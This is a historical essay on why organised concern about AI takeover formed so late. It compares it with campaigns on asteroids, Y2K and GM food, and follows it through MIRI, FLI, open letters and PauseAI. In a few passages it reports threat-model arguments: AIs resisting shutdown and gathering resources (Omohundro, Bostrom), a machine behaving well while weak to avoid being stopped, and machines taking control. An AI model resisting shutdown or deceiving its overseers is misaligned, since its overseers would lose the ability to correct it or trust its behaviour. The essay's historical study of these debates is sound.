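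Nobody could work out the odds or the date of a machine takeover, because there were no earlier takeovers to count and the predicted dates for superhuman machines ranged from 2005 to never.

But knowing the odds was not enough to produce action. A Harvard astronomer had written about the danger in 1941. In July 1981, at a NASA workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, scientists and military experts estimated the risk, heard a proposal for a search telescope and discussed using nuclear explosives to destroy an approaching asteroid. NASA never published the results. Chapman (1998), who had taken part, concluded in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that the chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report. For most of the next eight years, the public heard almost nothing about it.

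In 1989 a few people started to push for action on asteroids. Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, described the workshop's conclusions in a popular book, and Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff members. The professional society of American aerospace engineers then lobbied Congress for a better search. Terry Dawson, who worked for the chairman of the House science committee, drafted instructions to NASA, which the committee issued in September 1990. The committee reasoned that a collision was extremely unlikely, but the consequences would be so large that it was "only prudent" to study the danger and get ready for it.

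The first result was NASA's 1992 report, which proposed six telescopes that would photograph the sky repeatedly while computers picked out the dots that moved against the stars. Astronomers would work out each asteroid's orbit and could then predict its path for decades. The system would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and within twenty years it would find more than 90% of the dangerous asteroids over a kilometre wide.

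A second workshop, on how to deflect an asteroid, went badly. Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb and Reagan's missile defence, took a prominent part, and the organisers kept reporters out. Some of the weapons researchers had prepared plans to shoot down small asteroids, which burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Astronomers complained about the "giggle factor". Columnists had already made fun of Vice-President Quayle for raising the subject in a speech.

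NASA gave the asteroid search little support. It printed few copies of the two reports, issued no press release, and gave the search less than $500,000 in 1993, a third of what it had reportedly planned. Its head of space science thought the project would compete with the basic research he preferred. A poll at the time found that only a quarter of Americans had heard of the danger from asteroids.

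Then, in July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left black spots as big as the Earth. People could see the spots through small telescopes and follow the impacts on the World Wide Web. Before the last piece struck, Congress had asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. Shoemaker's committee produced one that would cost about $60 million in total. NASA sent it to Congress in 1995 but recommended against starting, because money was short.

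The next push for action came in March 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the earth in 2028 and withdrew the warning a day later. The House held a hearing on 21 May, while the comet film *Deep Impact* was in cinemas. *Asteroids* (Cherry 1998), written for NASA, reports that the chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, scolded the agency for finding $50 million to send pictures of the earth into people's living rooms but not a few million for asteroids. NASA's witness said the search budget had doubled to $3 million a year, and committed the agency to cataloguing 90% of the objects over a kilometre wide within a decade. Rohrabacher and another member told every witness to write a two-page action plan.

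That July NASA announced a new office to coordinate the search. Funding stayed tight, and in 2000 the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that the search was years behind schedule and that astronomers still complained of people giggling at the subject. But Morrison (2002) told Congress in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* that astronomers had found more than half of the large asteroids, and Solar Daily reports that they have since passed the 1998 goal.

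Fiction did not prevent any of this. NASA took the name Spaceguard from a 1973 novel by Arthur C. Clarke, who also helped to create HAL. Ridicule probably delayed the search, but astronomers could answer it with an estimate of the risk, a price for the search and, after 1994, photographs of a comet hitting Jupiter. The films don't deserve much of the credit either. *Deep Impact* came out six years after the Spaceguard report, and Chapman thinks the false alarm revived Congress's interest.

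Asteroids are less clear evidence about remoteness, because an impact was improbable but could come in any year. Chapman told Congress that one of the undiscovered asteroids might strike "even this afternoon". Krauthammer's machines were remote in time. Someone who expected them in 2300 could reasonably leave the problem to later generations, whereas putting off the asteroid search for ten years meant ten more years of risk. Remoteness may therefore still partly explain why no AI-risk movement formed, at least among people who accepted the long timescales. It does not explain the reaction to Vinge or Warwick, who expected superior machines within decades.

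The asteroid campaigners could also start with telescopes, which their opponents could accept. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued with Teller because he worried that a technology for pushing asteroids away from the earth would also let a madman push one towards it, but telescopes could not hurt anyone. The association that I. J. Good wanted for AI would have been equally harmless, but it had no one like Morrison to take the idea to Congress.

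The people calling for action on asteroids also stood to benefit from it. A search meant more telescopes for astronomers, and asteroid defence might have given weapons laboratories new work after the Cold War. This made outsiders suspicious, but it also gave capable people a professional reason to keep going. A serious response to machine takeover, however, might have meant less or slower AI development, and the people best qualified to ask for it made their living from AI research.

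### The year 2000 bug

To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so 1965 became 65. In 2000 many computers would have read 00 as 1900, as Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) explains. A pension program calculating the age of someone born in 1930 would have subtracted 30 from 0 and got minus 30. It might then have stopped running or withheld the pension.

Programmers knew how to fix the year 2000 bug. They could store all four digits of the year, or tell the program to treat low numbers as years from 2000 onward, and then set a computer's clock forward to check the result. The hard part was finding every affected date in millions of lines of old code before a fixed deadline.

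GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covered the year 2000 bug in its February 1997 series on high-risk areas and published guides to assessing, testing and planning for failures. In February 1998 Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen. By April 1999 its hotline had taken more than 100,000 calls, according to a list of press releases from the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion (1999). In March 1998 the economist Edward Yardeni was warning of a worldwide recession, and his *Year 2000 Recession?* (Yardeni, 1998) advised readers to "prepare for the worst" and hope for the best. The United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded an International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) in Washington.

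Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Koskinen told reporters that the result was worth the billions of dollars spent on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000). Later that month he argued in an interview, *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), that the quiet new year showed how well the repairs had worked. The Senate committee on the problem called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000). Critics pointed out that countries which had done much less also had few failures, though both sides agreed that a great many people had acted.

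Of the three alarms, the year 2000 bug was the least like machine takeover. A bank that ignored the bug risked losing its own money in a known week, so it had reason to pay programmers without pressure from a campaign. Self-interest was not enough for every company, though. American regulators required companies to tell investors how they were preparing, but in early 1998 some still did not mention the subject.

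Other alarms do not seem to explain why nobody organised against machine takeover. Nobody had done so in the early 1990s either, before Dolly and before most people had heard of the year 2000 bug. The alarms that did lead to action also overlapped without crowding one another out. Yardeni's warning about the bug is dated 17 March 1998, the day a NASA panel met in Houston to discuss asteroid searches. Still, the bug was the biggest computer worry of the decade and may well have taken some of the public's limited attention to computers.

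### Genetically modified food

One objection to these comparisons is that officials and insiders led most of the action. There were no public marches for telescopes to track asteroids, for example. The three alarms may help explain why governments ignored machine takeover, but they are much less useful for explaining why the public did not organise. Genetically modified (GM) food is a better comparison for that question, because campaigners acted first and governments responded to them.

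Genetic modification means moving genes directly into an organism, often from another species. In 1973 two scientists in California showed how to do it. In 1996 the American company Monsanto began shipping to Europe soybeans with a bacterial gene that let the plants survive the company's weedkiller.

*Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) draws on interviews with the movement's founders and traces it to the United States in the mid-1970s, long before the soybeans, when scientists and residents in several cities began publicly debating the new technique. Many of the early critics had campaigned against nuclear power or the Vietnam War. They regretted that nobody had questioned nuclear power and industrial chemicals early enough to change their course, and they did not want to repeat that mistake.

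For twenty years, critics of genetic engineering had little money, little press attention and no lasting victories, but they kept in regular contact. The Council for Responsible Genetics met twice a year to work out its criticisms, and it discussed GM crops before anyone had a realistic prospect of making them. Stuart Newman, an early member, remembered bringing up the genetic modification of human beings at the end of every meeting, as "a lone voice". His concern was at least as far from reality as a machine takeover, but he had a place to raise it because the group also dealt with more immediate problems. Schurman and Munro counted three American groups with someone working on agricultural biotechnology in the 1970s, fourteen in the 1980s and nearly thirty in the 1990s.

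The ideas reached Europe partly through a 1986 meeting in Washington between Benedikt Haerlin, a German Green politician, and the American campaigner Jeremy Rifkin. Ten years later Haerlin was coordinating a Greenpeace campaign with fifteen full-time campaigners. According to a press profile republished by IATP, an activist network was "ready to pounce" by the time the European Union approved Monsanto's soybeans in April 1996. Greenpeace blockaded the ports where the beans arrived. Other groups pulled up trial crops and picketed supermarkets, and an environmental foundation paid for part of the British campaign.

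Campaigners against GM food won a great deal in Europe. Large food retailers took GM ingredients out of their own brands, as Murphy and Levidow recount. Governments decided in June 1999 to stop approving new GM products, according to Tiberghien and Papic. In Britain, Monsanto's £1 million advertising campaign coincided with a newspaper article by Prince Charles against GM food, and the government delayed commercial planting, according to The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe*. American soy exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*. The campaign failed to stop the crops elsewhere. Farmers worldwide planted 4 million acres of them in 1996 and more than 100 million in 2000, as Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* reports.

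The campaign succeeded in Europe without a disaster or agreement among experts. No one was known to have died from eating GM food, and many scientists considered it safe. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister, said of European consumers in The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, "It does not matter what research shows; they just do not want it." The Canadian Encyclopedia gives Europe's recent experience of "mad cow" disease as the background to this opposition. British ministers had assured the public that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that the disease had probably killed people. After that, official reassurance about soybeans a few months later persuaded few people.

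So AI researchers' denials alone could not have made a movement impossible. But opponents of GM food could refuse to buy it every time they went shopping, and a supermarket that lost customers could change its suppliers within months. A Greenpeace campaigner, Monica Holbach, told Smith (2006) that GM food had been "a danger that could be avoided", unlike climate change, "which is simply there". Most of the people who predicted a machine takeover described it as unavoidable.

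### Which conditions separate the cases

The table sets the four alarms beside machine takeover.

| Alarm | Expert agreement | Triggering event | Deadline | Remedy | Responsible body | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Wide agreement that nobody should try it yet | Dolly, February 1997 | None | Funding ban and moratorium | The president; Congress | Hardly any needed |
| Asteroids | Strong on the odds, divided on defences | Comet hits Jupiter, 1994; false alarm, 1998 | None | Telescope survey | NASA | Up to $3 million a year, plus private donations |
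| Year 2000 bug | Strong on the fault, divided on how bad it would be | None needed | 1 January 2000 | Repair and test | Owners of computers; a presidential council | Billions |
| GM food | Divided | Soybean shipments, 1996 | Each shipment and approval | Boycott, labels, moratorium | Supermarkets; European governments | Greenpeace and foundations |
| Machine takeover | Mostly dismissive or silent | Deep Blue, May 1997 | None agreed | None with organised support | None that anyone pressed | None for campaigning |

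Several explanations account poorly for the difference. None of the four alarms needed a disaster first. Being a subject of fiction did not set machine takeover apart, because fiction had also covered cloning and asteroids before politicians took them up. A deadline clearly helped bring action on the year 2000 bug, but cloning and asteroids had none.

All four alarms had a remedy and a responsible body, which machine takeover lacked. The campaigns against Lotus's consumer database and the Clipper chip also had both. The role of money is less clear, because the cloning order needed hardly any and the early critics of GM food survived for years on very little. Money seems to have mattered more for turning a small group into a large campaign, as Greenpeace did in 1996.

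The table leaves out the believers' attitude, which separates the cases just as well. No astronomer looked forward to an impact, and the people who warned about GM food were not those developing it. But the firmest believers in machine takeover, such as Moravec, Kurzweil and the Extropians, were mostly enthusiasts.

This may be why no remedy caught on. Some had been proposed, such as Weld and Etzioni's safety rules for software agents, but people have to want a remedy badly enough to spend years asking for it. The asteroid search made no progress between 1981 and 1989 because nobody was taking the case to politicians, even though its supporters already had an estimate of the danger and a telescope design.

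### What four cases can prove

Comparisons like these are good at showing that a condition was unnecessary, because one counterexample is enough. A movement grew against GM food without expert agreement, and a government acted on asteroids when three-quarters of the public had never heard of the danger.

These four alarms are much worse at showing what would have been enough to bring action, since they are well known because people acted on them. A fair test would include dangers that had a clear remedy and a responsible body but still got no response. The asteroid plans of 1981 are one example, and there may be many others that nobody remembers.

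The six conditions also miss things that can decide the outcome, as the case of GM food shows. The United States had the same crops and arguments as Europe, and nearly thirty groups making those arguments, yet Schurman and Munro found that the movement against GM food won a broad popular base only in Europe. Every column in the table would look similar for both, but Europe also had recent food scares and large environmental organisations used to direct action.

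Perhaps machine takeover had no well-supported remedy because so few people took it seriously, rather than the reverse. With asteroids, concern and the remedy seem to have grown together. Congress asked for a study before there was an official plan, and once the plan existed, Congress had something to demand.

GM food is the only comparison here with a real movement. Greenpeace's campaign came 23 years after the first gene transfer, so a decade without a mass movement against machine takeover is not surprising in itself. The greater difference is that critics of genetic engineering spent those years meeting, publishing and training one another, while the most regular discussions of superhuman machines took place among people who hoped to become such machines themselves.

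## What had to change before AI-risk organisations formed?

The first organisation devoted to superhuman AI opened in July 2000, and its founders wanted to build such a machine as fast as they could. Within a few years they came to fear it. Famous scientists and large donors began to address the danger in 2014, but their money went mostly to research. Public campaigning for limits on such machines began in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT let ordinary people talk to a computer.

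### Bill Joy's warning

Few people in the computer industry were more credible than Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had written much of a widely used version of the Unix operating system. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, the cover story of Wired's April issue, traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998. He was sitting in a hotel bar with John Searle when Ray Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from a conference panel. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle made his usual objection about consciousness. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and began to worry.

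Joy's forecast depended on hardware. Until 1999 he expected computer chips to reach their physical limits around 2010. Then a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical, and he concluded that progress could continue for another thirty years. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months doubles twenty times in thirty years, which multiplies it by about a million. In *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, an October 1999 talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Joy had already predicted machines a million times as powerful by 2029. In Wired he added that an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030, and that robots that made improved copies of themselves would then be a small step away.

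He worried most that robots, engineered germs and molecule-sized machines might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but a small group might one day be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone.

Joy quoted Hans Moravec on what robots could do to people. When North and South America joined, northern mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would similarly push the price of matter, energy and space beyond what people could pay. As in Kaczynski's argument about drift, this could happen even if the machines weren't hostile. But Moravec added that governments could tax the robots and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

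Joy rejected two possible ways to escape the danger. Emigrating to other planets would leave most people behind, and Eric Drexler's proposed shield of tiny defensive machines might attack the living things it was supposed to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. Joy instead proposed what he called relinquishment, giving up research that was too dangerous. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons and by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical ones. Enforcing something similar would require inspectors with access to companies and computer networks, and scientists with an ethical code and the courage to report one another.

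The American renunciation of germ warfare was a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it lost little by giving up biological ones, which had no commercial market. Joy admitted that robotics and genetics did not divide neatly into military and commercial work, and he did not say which computer research should stop. He thought his own work might be helping to build the technology that would replace humanity, but he continued it, saying he could imagine having to give it up one day.

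Replies came quickly. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the Extropians' website in May, accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on the subject and called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil answered that only a totalitarian world government could stop technology on that scale, though he accepted narrow limits, such as the Foresight Institute's rule on self-copying machines. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid objected that Joy had left out society, which would shape these technologies as they developed. They had a reasonable point, but they assumed that somebody would organise that effort.

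Nobody did, although the essay stayed in the news. In October, Dixon (2000) was still explaining it in *Manifest Technology* to readers of a local New Jersey paper, under a heading about whether the future would be "Star Trek or Terminator?"

Joy had supplied an expert's authority and a remedy of sorts, but he asked for discussion rather than specific action by a particular body. His immediate hope was to take part in "a much larger discussion". He had raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and proposed that the American Academy take it up through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. David Morrison, by contrast, had offered congressional staff a telescope survey with a stated price. Joy was worried about three technologies at once and had a full-time job at Sun, and in 2005 he joined a venture capital firm. He also had few obvious recruits,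 since enthusiasts for superhuman machines disagreed with him and he took care to say that he was not a Luddite.

### An institute to build the machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular on the Extropians' e-mail list, was twenty when he published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000. *The Plan to Singularity* argued that nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, and that a superhuman intelligence was the best hope of preventing this, so it had to be built before nanotechnology (Yudkowsky, 2000). He set 2010 as the target but preferred 2005.

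The plan had three main stages. Volunteers would write the core of an AI program and share it freely. Companies would then use the program to find errors in their own software, and the savings would support an industry that kept improving the program. Finally, a small team would produce a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to do so again. I. J. Good had described this runaway process in 1965 as something that might happen to humanity, whereas Yudkowsky treated it as a project to manage.

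An advocacy organisation needs attention, and Yudkowsky hoped to avoid it. His ideal circumstances included rich supporters in Silicon Valley and "no interference from politicians, no fad television programs about the Singularity". He wanted his side to resist regulation of AI, or evade it if resistance failed, and considered moving the project to Australia or China. He doubted that the project would stay secret, so he also wrote at length about winning over journalists and the public. He did not expect much money from ordinary people, because charities typically got 80% of their funds from a few large donors.

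On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky and a couple who supported him, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The following April, Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". The founders cared about safety, and their official mission was to create a "Friendly" AI, but they thought of friendliness as a feature of the machine they were going to build.

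Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in 2003 with the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it were clever enough, it would turn everything it could reach, including people, into paperclips, without any malice. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. Wired had joked about this idea in 1997, on HAL's birthday.

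The institute's tax forms show a more gradual change. In 2007 its stated mission became developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI, and in 2010 it added improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. In a 2011 brochure, the Singularity Institute promised to make the effects of advanced machine intelligence "beneficial for society". The brochure also quoted Jaron Lanier, who had been unimpressed by Deep Blue, as evidence that such ideas had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley", although he had meant the remark as a complaint.

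### Living on a few donors

For its first years, the institute's research depended on support from one couple, the Atkinses. In November 2002 they ran into financial trouble and withdrew it. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the institute's followers that his fellowship had paid him $24,000 a year and given him free lodging in a property the couple owned. Another donor had covered the next four months, and after that he would have to live on his savings.

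Yudkowsky did not expect big foundations to help. He wrote that their fields of interest were too narrow, their grants took too long, and their committees consisted of people "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He had a reason to blame the foundations' caution, since his own institute had little to show them. But astronomers had complained of a similar "giggle factor" when they asked for money to look for asteroids, even though they could cite craters as evidence of past impacts.

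He thought individuals were the most likely source of money, and he was right. Over the winter of 2005–06 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched other donors' gifts up to $100,000. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford. In 2007 Thiel and two other men gave $323,000 between them, according to *SIAI* (2011), a would-be donor's review of the institute's tax forms. The reviewer had expected to find many small donors. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's income, which badly hurt the still fragile institute.

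The institute's writing brought in people as well as money. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum about clear thinking, which became one of the institute's main sources of recruits. A year later he began publishing a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. Several of the institute's larger donors first heard of it through the story.

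Karnofsky (2011) was sceptical of the institute when he interviewed its staff in February 2011 for GiveWell, an organisation he had helped to found that tells donors which charities do the most good. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. Staff were working on the theory of AI goals, academic papers and two books on rationality, but nobody was preparing a request to a government. They were also discussing a panel of experts to assess the evidence on nutrition, partly to demonstrate their own good judgement.

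Karnofsky agreed that an AI with the wrong goals could threaten human existence, but he doubted that this team could do much about it. He noted that the people best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them, and he suggested that the team prove itself by making something useful, such as better translation software. The staff replied that publishing real advances in AI might bring the danger closer. Their best evidence of outside support was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had become a donor after spending several days around San Francisco looking for someone with a good rebuttal to their arguments and finding no one.

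By 2011 a group that feared superhuman AI had staff and a modest surplus, but it still had nothing to ask the public or politicians to do. When Karnofsky asked whether much more money would let it do much more, the group said it had no immediate plans for the extra money. This counts against the idea that a lack of money alone had held back a movement.

### Experts join in

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the study of AI risk a place in a university. Its money came through a new Oxford school that James Martin, a writer on computing, had endowed to study the century's problems. Bostrom had helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, so he came from much the same circles as Yudkowsky. But his institute studied many dangers to humanity and had no plan to build an AI.

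Leading AI researchers first examined the question together in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society. He commissioned a panel on AI's long-term future and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to agree on safety rules for gene splicing.

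In its interim report, the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, but it recommended more research on predicting and checking what complex programs would do. Horvitz told the New York Times that talk of a singularity had begun to appeal to people in the way the Rapture does, the belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven, and he thought the field should respond. Britain's AI society had also wanted to correct such talk in 2000, but its committee, unlike Horvitz's panel, declined to discuss the distant future.

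Other signs of respectability followed. In December 2009 the third edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky for the first time. In 2013, after selling its summit, the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and decided to put less effort into reaching the public and more into mathematics.

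Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, took the case to a wide readership. He argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable machine could have almost any aim. As Omohundro had pointed out, most aims give a machine reasons to gather resources and resist being shut down. Bostrom added that a machine clever enough to see this would also behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise stop it, so good behaviour in the laboratory would prove very little. His argument addressed the question that Krauthammer and Warwick had left open, of how a machine without malice could come to oppose its makers. A sceptic could still reply that real machines might never have such single-minded goals, or that they would make clumsy attempts at deception long before they made successful ones.

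The timing helped Bostrom. In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and technology companies had begun competing to hire people who could build such systems. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book and suggested that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

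The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark founded with three others in 2014, turned this attention into a research agenda. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers and people worried about AI to a conference in Puerto Rico, and published an open letter that thousands signed. Musk then gave it $10 million, and that July it made its first grants, about $7 million for 37 research projects. The letter's signatories called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, without asking anyone to stop working on AI. Researchers could therefore sign it without embarrassment, and perhaps win a grant. Weld and Etzioni had urged their colleagues to do such research in 1994, but there was no money for it then.

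### What the money bought

Effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010, encourages people to use evidence and calculation to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members started with malaria nets and other cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. Some concluded that reducing even a small risk of human extinction would do more good, because so many people might live in the future.

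Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, which gave away much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2012 he had explained publicly why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the importance of the problem, and Open Philanthropy made AI safety one of its main areas. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* lists 2017 grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to start a centre in Washington for research on technology and security, 110 times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2011. Its grants to MIRI had passed $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

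MIRI still had few supporters. Its *Transparency and Financials* reports 4,488 donors since 2000, fewer than half the number who signed the petition against the Clipper chip in its first two weeks. Ten donors had each given at least $500,000, including Thiel, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and several people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency.

Some of the money and contacts also went into building AI. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg used the Singularity Summit to meet Thiel, who became an early investor in their company, DeepMind. Musk and Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015, with the stated aim of ensuring that advanced AI benefited everyone. Dario Amodei, who had joined a 2011 phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. All three companies had founders or backers who took the danger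 seriously, and some of them reasoned, much as Yudkowsky had in 2000, that if somebody was going to build advanced AI, it should be somebody careful. This made it awkward for the same network to call for a halt.

### 2023: a demand with a date on it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

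The letter had most of what the warnings of the 1990s lacked. Its target was clear, because only a few companies could train such systems, and it asked them to stop a specific, recognisable act that they were likely to carry out soon. It resembled the campaign against Lotus's database, but Lotus only had to drop a side product, whereas the AI companies would have had to suspend their main work while their rivals caught up. No leading laboratory paused in response.

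In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In the 1980s he had objected to military work, but now he thought that machines might become more intelligent than people and take control. Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

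Governments responded within months. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked. Timelines counts 28 signatories to its declaration, among them the United States and China. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI that spring, and a few supporters held its first protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office in May. PauseAI asks governments to agree on an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems. It is the clearest early example of an advocacy organisation against AI takeover, because it has volunteers, local groups and a demand that governments could grant. Its early demonstrations drew dozens of people, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign had drawn hundreds of thousands.

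MIRI also went back to the public, with a much harsher message than before. It had once planned to dodge regulators, but now it asked for a worldwide ban on AI development. On its website, MIRI calls its past efforts a failure and says that the only reasonable response is "to stop AI development altogether" until researchers know how to make it safe. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestseller called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

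There were no public statements about AI in the 1990s like those of 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In July 2026 over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

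The campaigners still have little money compared with the industry they want to restrain. The Future of Life Institute spent $17.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. MIRI spent $6.51 million that year on an income of $1.53 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, so it was relying largely on earlier gifts. Together they spent less than a quarter of the $100 million or more that Altman said GPT-4 cost to train.

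Public worry was growing as well. Monmouth University found that the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023. The second poll came after ChatGPT but before the letters, so the letters cannot explain the rise. The Pew Research Center, which asks more broadly about AI in daily life, found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. That increase could have come from the technology, the letters or the coverage of both, and Pew's figures include people who were thinking about their jobs.

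### Did donors create the movement?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has argued at length that rich people paid for the alarm about AI. In December 2023 she estimated that effective altruists had put about half a billion dollars into the field, and argued that a few donors had funded so many institutes, fellowships and publications that a small group's belief looked like a broad consensus. Politico had reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy's money was supporting AI advisers in congressional offices. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also criticise the ideas themselves, which they trace back to the Extropians and other transhumanists.

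The same few names recur in the accounts of nearly every early organisation. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million on paper. Campaigners also pay for some of the polls they quote. With its 2025 statement, the institute released one such poll, in which 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe. Respondents who had never thought about the question may have agreed mainly because of the word "safe".

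Defenders of the movement reply that wealthy patrons are normal in politics, and that AI companies have far more money to spend on lobbying. An environmental foundation helped to pay for Britain's campaign against GM food, for example, but many of the shoppers who avoided GM soybeans had presumably never heard of the foundation. Weiss-Blatt's argument fits Hinton even less well, because he already had computing's highest prize and a well-paid job at Google before he spoke out, and did not need a grant. In any case, the source of an argument's funding is a reason to check it carefully, but cannot show that it is wrong.

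The other explanation is that capable machines made the danger believable. This fits the dates of the public campaign better, but not those of the organisations behind it.

| What had been missing | When it arrived | Main sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Believers who wanted to prevent a takeover | 2000–2003 | Yudkowsky's change of mind |
| Money | 2006 for one small institute; 2015–2017 for a whole field | Thiel's matching gifts; grants from Musk and Open Philanthropy |
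| Well-known experts | 2014–2015, and many more in 2023 | Hawking and Russell, then Hinton |
| A definite remedy and target | March 2023 | The request for a six-month pause |
| Machines that anyone could try | November 2022 | ChatGPT |

The Singularity Institute was founded twelve years before the image-recognition contest of 2012, so a small organisation could form without impressive machines. Such machines probably did matter to some later donors and experts. Karnofsky knew most of the arguments in 2011 but was not persuaded to support the work until the middle of the decade, by which time the technology had advanced and experts' views had changed.

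Money did not produce a public campaign either. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. The match was as dramatic as Kasparov's defeat, and this time there were institutes with funds, a bestselling book and several famous scientists ready to explain the danger, but no marches or petitions for a pause followed. The comparison is imperfect, because the donors were paying for research and hadn't asked anyone to organise a march. Even so, the lack of a campaign suggests that they weren't trying to create a panic.

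The first big open letter appeared sixteen weeks after ChatGPT. It came so quickly because the Future of Life Institute was already eight years old and had staff, a mailing list and practice in collecting researchers' signatures. Campaigners against GM food had likewise been meeting for twenty years when GM soybeans arrived. Without the existing AI-risk network, chatbots would almost certainly still have caused some alarm, but it might have been mostly about cheating in schools, lost jobs and false information.

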